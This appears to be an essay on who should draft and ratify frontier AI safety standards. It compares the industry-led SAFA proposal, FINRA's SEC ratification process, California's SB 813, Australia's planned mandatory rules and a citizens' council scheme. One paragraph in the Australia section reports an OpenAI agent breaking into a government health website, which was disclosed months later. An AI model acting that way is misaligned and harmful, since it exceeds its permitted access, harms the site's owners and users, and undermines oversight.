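By contrast, the American plan for an industry body would leave out the public reviewer. It grew out of a proposal that Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, published in July 2026. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, he wanted a body backed by the US government and funded by AI companies to test leading models for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, biology and deception. Independent experts would hold most of the board seats, and the rest would go to representatives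 of industry, government and open-source developers. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them to enter the US market. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea within a day or so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed with its direction but had argued in June for a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models.

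OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on an AI standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. Most other details come from unnamed sources. The Information first reported the talks in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, and on 24 September it gave the body's tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but that a draft White House order did not win enough support within the administration.

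*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李, gives a fuller account of the same report in Chinese. SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting accidents, define how companies should carry out their existing safety promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI, a federal centre, already tests some models, but some members of the group doubted that it had enough resources.

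| Claim about the plan | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working on a standards body | OpenAI, publicly |
| The idea came from Hassabis's proposal | OpenAI, publicly |
| The name, functions and launch date | Unnamed sources |
| No government oversight | Unnamed sources |
| Meta and many open-model developers are outside the first round of assessments | Unnamed sources |

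No launch had been confirmed by early December 2026. Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August but remained chair of Google DeepMind. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that he was at Buckingham Palace on 4 December to support a set of voluntary principles on AI, and that he has called for international standards.

It is still unclear who would draft SAFA's standards. The working group was discussing candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, including Sriram Krishnan, who advised President Trump on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science office, but it had not yet approached all of them. Leaders with ties to both parties would offer some political balance, but the companies would still have chosen them.

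If the unnamed sources are right, no public body would ratify the standards. SAFA's own board might approve them, which would be a real check if the board kept Hassabis's independent majority. It isn't clear whether the current plan keeps it. Without such a majority, the same three companies could control both the drafting and the ratification of standards that mainly govern them.

### The "cartel" objection and the case for the plan

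In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to who would write them. His worry has a sound economic basis, because testing costs much the same for a small company as for a large one. If testing costs $20 million per release and each company makes two releases a year, the annual $40 million is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $40 billion, but 10% for one that earns $400 million.

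Makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, did something similar to keep plastic conduit out of the US National Electrical Code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that writes the code and attend its 1980 annual meeting, where a proposal to allow plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court refused to give the steel makers immunity from antitrust law. A small developer that lost business because of a SAFA standard might rely on that precedent, but doing so would take years and a lot of money.

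Hassabis's exemption for start-ups answers part of Gomez's objection. But SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment, so much depends on where it sets the threshold. A threshold just below Cohere's next model would hurt Cohere, and an outsider couldn't easily tell whether SAFA had chosen it for safety or competitive reasons.

Meta also objects. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg advised Trump against the plan. 李 adds that opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped stall the earlier proposal for a public-private regulator. Meta doesn't oppose all controls, because Zuckerberg joined the White House meeting on 29 September at which companies agreed to voluntary internal controls and independent auditors. But if its models later reached SAFA's threshold, Meta would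 face standards written by its rivals. Cohere and Meta both have commercial reasons to complain, but so did Qualcomm's rivals at IEEE.

Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that the companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standard-setting and auditing, not a regulator under White House control. A president could use such a regulator to reward friends and punish critics, and a private body would make that harder. Supporters of a private body can argue that it could start before Congress agrees on anything. Hassabis also wrote that the body needs substantial funding, probably mostly from industry, to hire good engineers and pay for large-scale tests.

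These are good reasons to let industry pay and contribute expertise, but they don't explain why nobody outside should approve the text. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in The Standard's *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion*, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. A standard that those companies approve by themselves starts with little public trust. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares what five large developers had proposed, finds a variety of proposals without clear rules, and argues that inclusive governance is among the most urgent needs.

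### How FINRA's rules get approved

The companies based SAFA on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokers and lives on fees from the industry. FINRA's rules normally go to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), before they take effect:

1. FINRA's staff write a rule and its board approves it.
2. FINRA files the rule with the SEC and explains its purpose and its effect on competition.
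3. The SEC publishes the proposal and takes comments from anyone.
4. Within 45 days, which it can extend to 90, the SEC approves the rule, rejects it or opens a longer review. The whole process can take at most 240 days from publication.
5. If the SEC misses its deadline, the rule counts as approved.

The SEC must approve a proposed FINRA rule if it is consistent with securities law. Some rules, such as those on fees, can take effect as soon as FINRA files them, but the SEC has 60 days to suspend them. This is accept-or-reject ratification, with approval as the default if the SEC does nothing. The SEC can also add to, change or delete FINRA's rules itself, which gives FINRA a reason to listen when SEC officials object to a draft.

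Most American brokers who deal with the public have to belong to FINRA, and they can appeal its penalties to the SEC and then to a court. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a broker before the SEC had reviewed the expulsion. The court thought the broker would probably succeed in arguing that a private body can't use such power without government review.

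SAFA would copy FINRA's funding and expertise but, according to the September reports, would have no equivalent of the SEC overseeing it. It might be lawful without one, because a body that companies join voluntarily doesn't exercise the government's power. A SAFA standard could still gain legal weight if a court treated it as evidence of what a careful developer does, or if a state required auditors to use it. The public would then live with a rule that no elected official or agency had approved.

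A public ratifier such as the SEC can approve a biased rule because it knows less than the people who wrote it, or because its leaders are close to the industry. But it has to take comments and give its reasons in public, so people who dislike a rule know whom to challenge.

### California and Australia

California first planned to have a public commission write the standards. *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes a version of his bill, SB 813, under which industry experts, academics and public officials would write voluntary standards together. An analysis for the California State Assembly says the commission would have set minimum standards, based on state law's requirements, and advanced standards for systems that substantially exceed that minimum.

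The bill changed before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. The Assembly passed it 67 to 6 on 30 August 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and it became law on 9 September. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office says a state agency will run a voluntary framework from 1 January, under which independent verification organisations will assess AI systems. The agency will require these organisations to have suitable expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess. It will also convene working groups to collect views on which safety standards to use. A companion law creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

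California thus avoids the risk of a deadlocked commission, but its auditors still need standards to audit against. If the state doesn't write them, auditors may use those of ISO or SAFA. The law's independence rules would then protect the assessment of a model, but they wouldn't show whether the standard behind it was neutral.

California may soon go further. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that on 18 November the state published proposals for mandatory standards, independent monitors inside the companies and emergency shutdown orders. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature on them from January.

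Australia plans mandatory standards from the start. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reports that a new Office of AI in the prime minister's department will draft them and that the government expects to introduce legislation in early 2027. On 10 November the government added duties for companies that build the most advanced models. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six: keep models secure, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish a safety framework and keep up with changing rules. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties".

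The announcement came after an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health website in June. OpenAI told the government only in September, by messaging a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that "social licence is absolutely critical", meaning roughly that the public has to accept how the companies operate.

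| | Who drafts | Who ratifies | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Its staff and board | The SEC | Fines or expulsion |
| SAFA, as the press describes it | Not yet known | No public body | Not yet known |
| California's SB 813 | State agency collects views on which standards to use | The agency runs the framework | Nothing, because it is voluntary |
| Australia's plan | Office of AI | Parliament | Penalties from a regulator |

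Australia's plan has the best claim to input legitimacy of the four, because elected members of parliament can amend or refuse the bill. But the government hasn't settled which companies the duties cover, what an independent evaluation includes or how fast "rapidly" is. If the answers go into regulations, much of the plan's advantage could disappear. Either house can usually strike out a regulation but can't rewrite it, and a regulation that nobody challenges in time stays in force. Officials would then hold most of the drafter's power under a law that parliament had debated in general terms.

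Foreign companies would also have had little say in choosing the Australians who wrote the rule. They can comment on it or stay out of the market, as they can with any national law. Companies that want one test for every country have a fair practical complaint, but it isn't a reason for Australia to accept a private American standard instead of its own rule.

### A citizens' council that chooses and doesn't write

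The public can make a decision without a parliament. James Harrington proposed in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656) that one assembly should debate and propose laws and another should only accept or refuse them. He compared this to two girls sharing a cake, where one cuts and the other chooses. Terrill Bouricius gave the idea a modern form in *Democracy Through Multi-Body Sortition* (2013). In his scheme, panels of volunteers write proposals and other panels improve them. A jury of randomly chosen citizens, which has no part in the drafting, then hears the arguments for and against and votes in secret.

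For AI standards, a citizens' council could choose among complete drafts from rival drafters. Suppose the seven voters with ideal points from 2 to 8 sit on the council, and one drafter wants a strictness of 9 while the other wants 1. If the strict drafter writes 8, the lax one can win with 3, which is closer to the middle member's ideal of 5. The strict drafter can then win with 6, and so on until both write something close to 5. A single drafter facing the same voters could get 8 if the old rule were 2. Competition moves the text towards the middle, even though the council cannot amend the drafts.

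This depends on real competition between the drafters. If three developers submit drafts at 1, 2 and 3, the council can only choose 3. An organiser would need to fund at least one drafter whom the developers didn't choose. Drafting is also slow. NIST took 16 months to produce one full draft on documentation, and the council would need at least two.

Random selection is also imperfect. If 55% of the public would prefer one of two drafts after hearing the arguments, a council of 101 people would choose it about 84% of the time. With 60% support, the figure rises to 98%. The council's mistakes would therefore mostly be in close cases, where they do less harm because nearly half the public would prefer the draft it chose.

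A harder problem is whether ordinary people can judge a text about model evaluations. They would have to decide whether the danger a rule might prevent justifies delaying a useful model by a month, and experts have no special authority on that. They wouldn't need to know how to write a test, just as a jury doesn't need to know how to perform an autopsy. But a single number in an annex can make a test useless, and the council would notice only if somebody told it. The rival drafters have good reason to tell it, because each wants the other's text to lose.

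Members of the council would gain from taking part, but everyone else would only learn that strangers had voted. Companies might also find it easier to dismiss a randomly chosen group than a parliament, and citizens couldn't vote the members out after a bad decision. A council would therefore work better as a stage before a regulator or parliament than as the only ratifier. No AI safety standard is known to have come from such a council, so a first trial could start with a question of values, such as how much risk to accept for an earlier release. The drafters would still choose the test methods.
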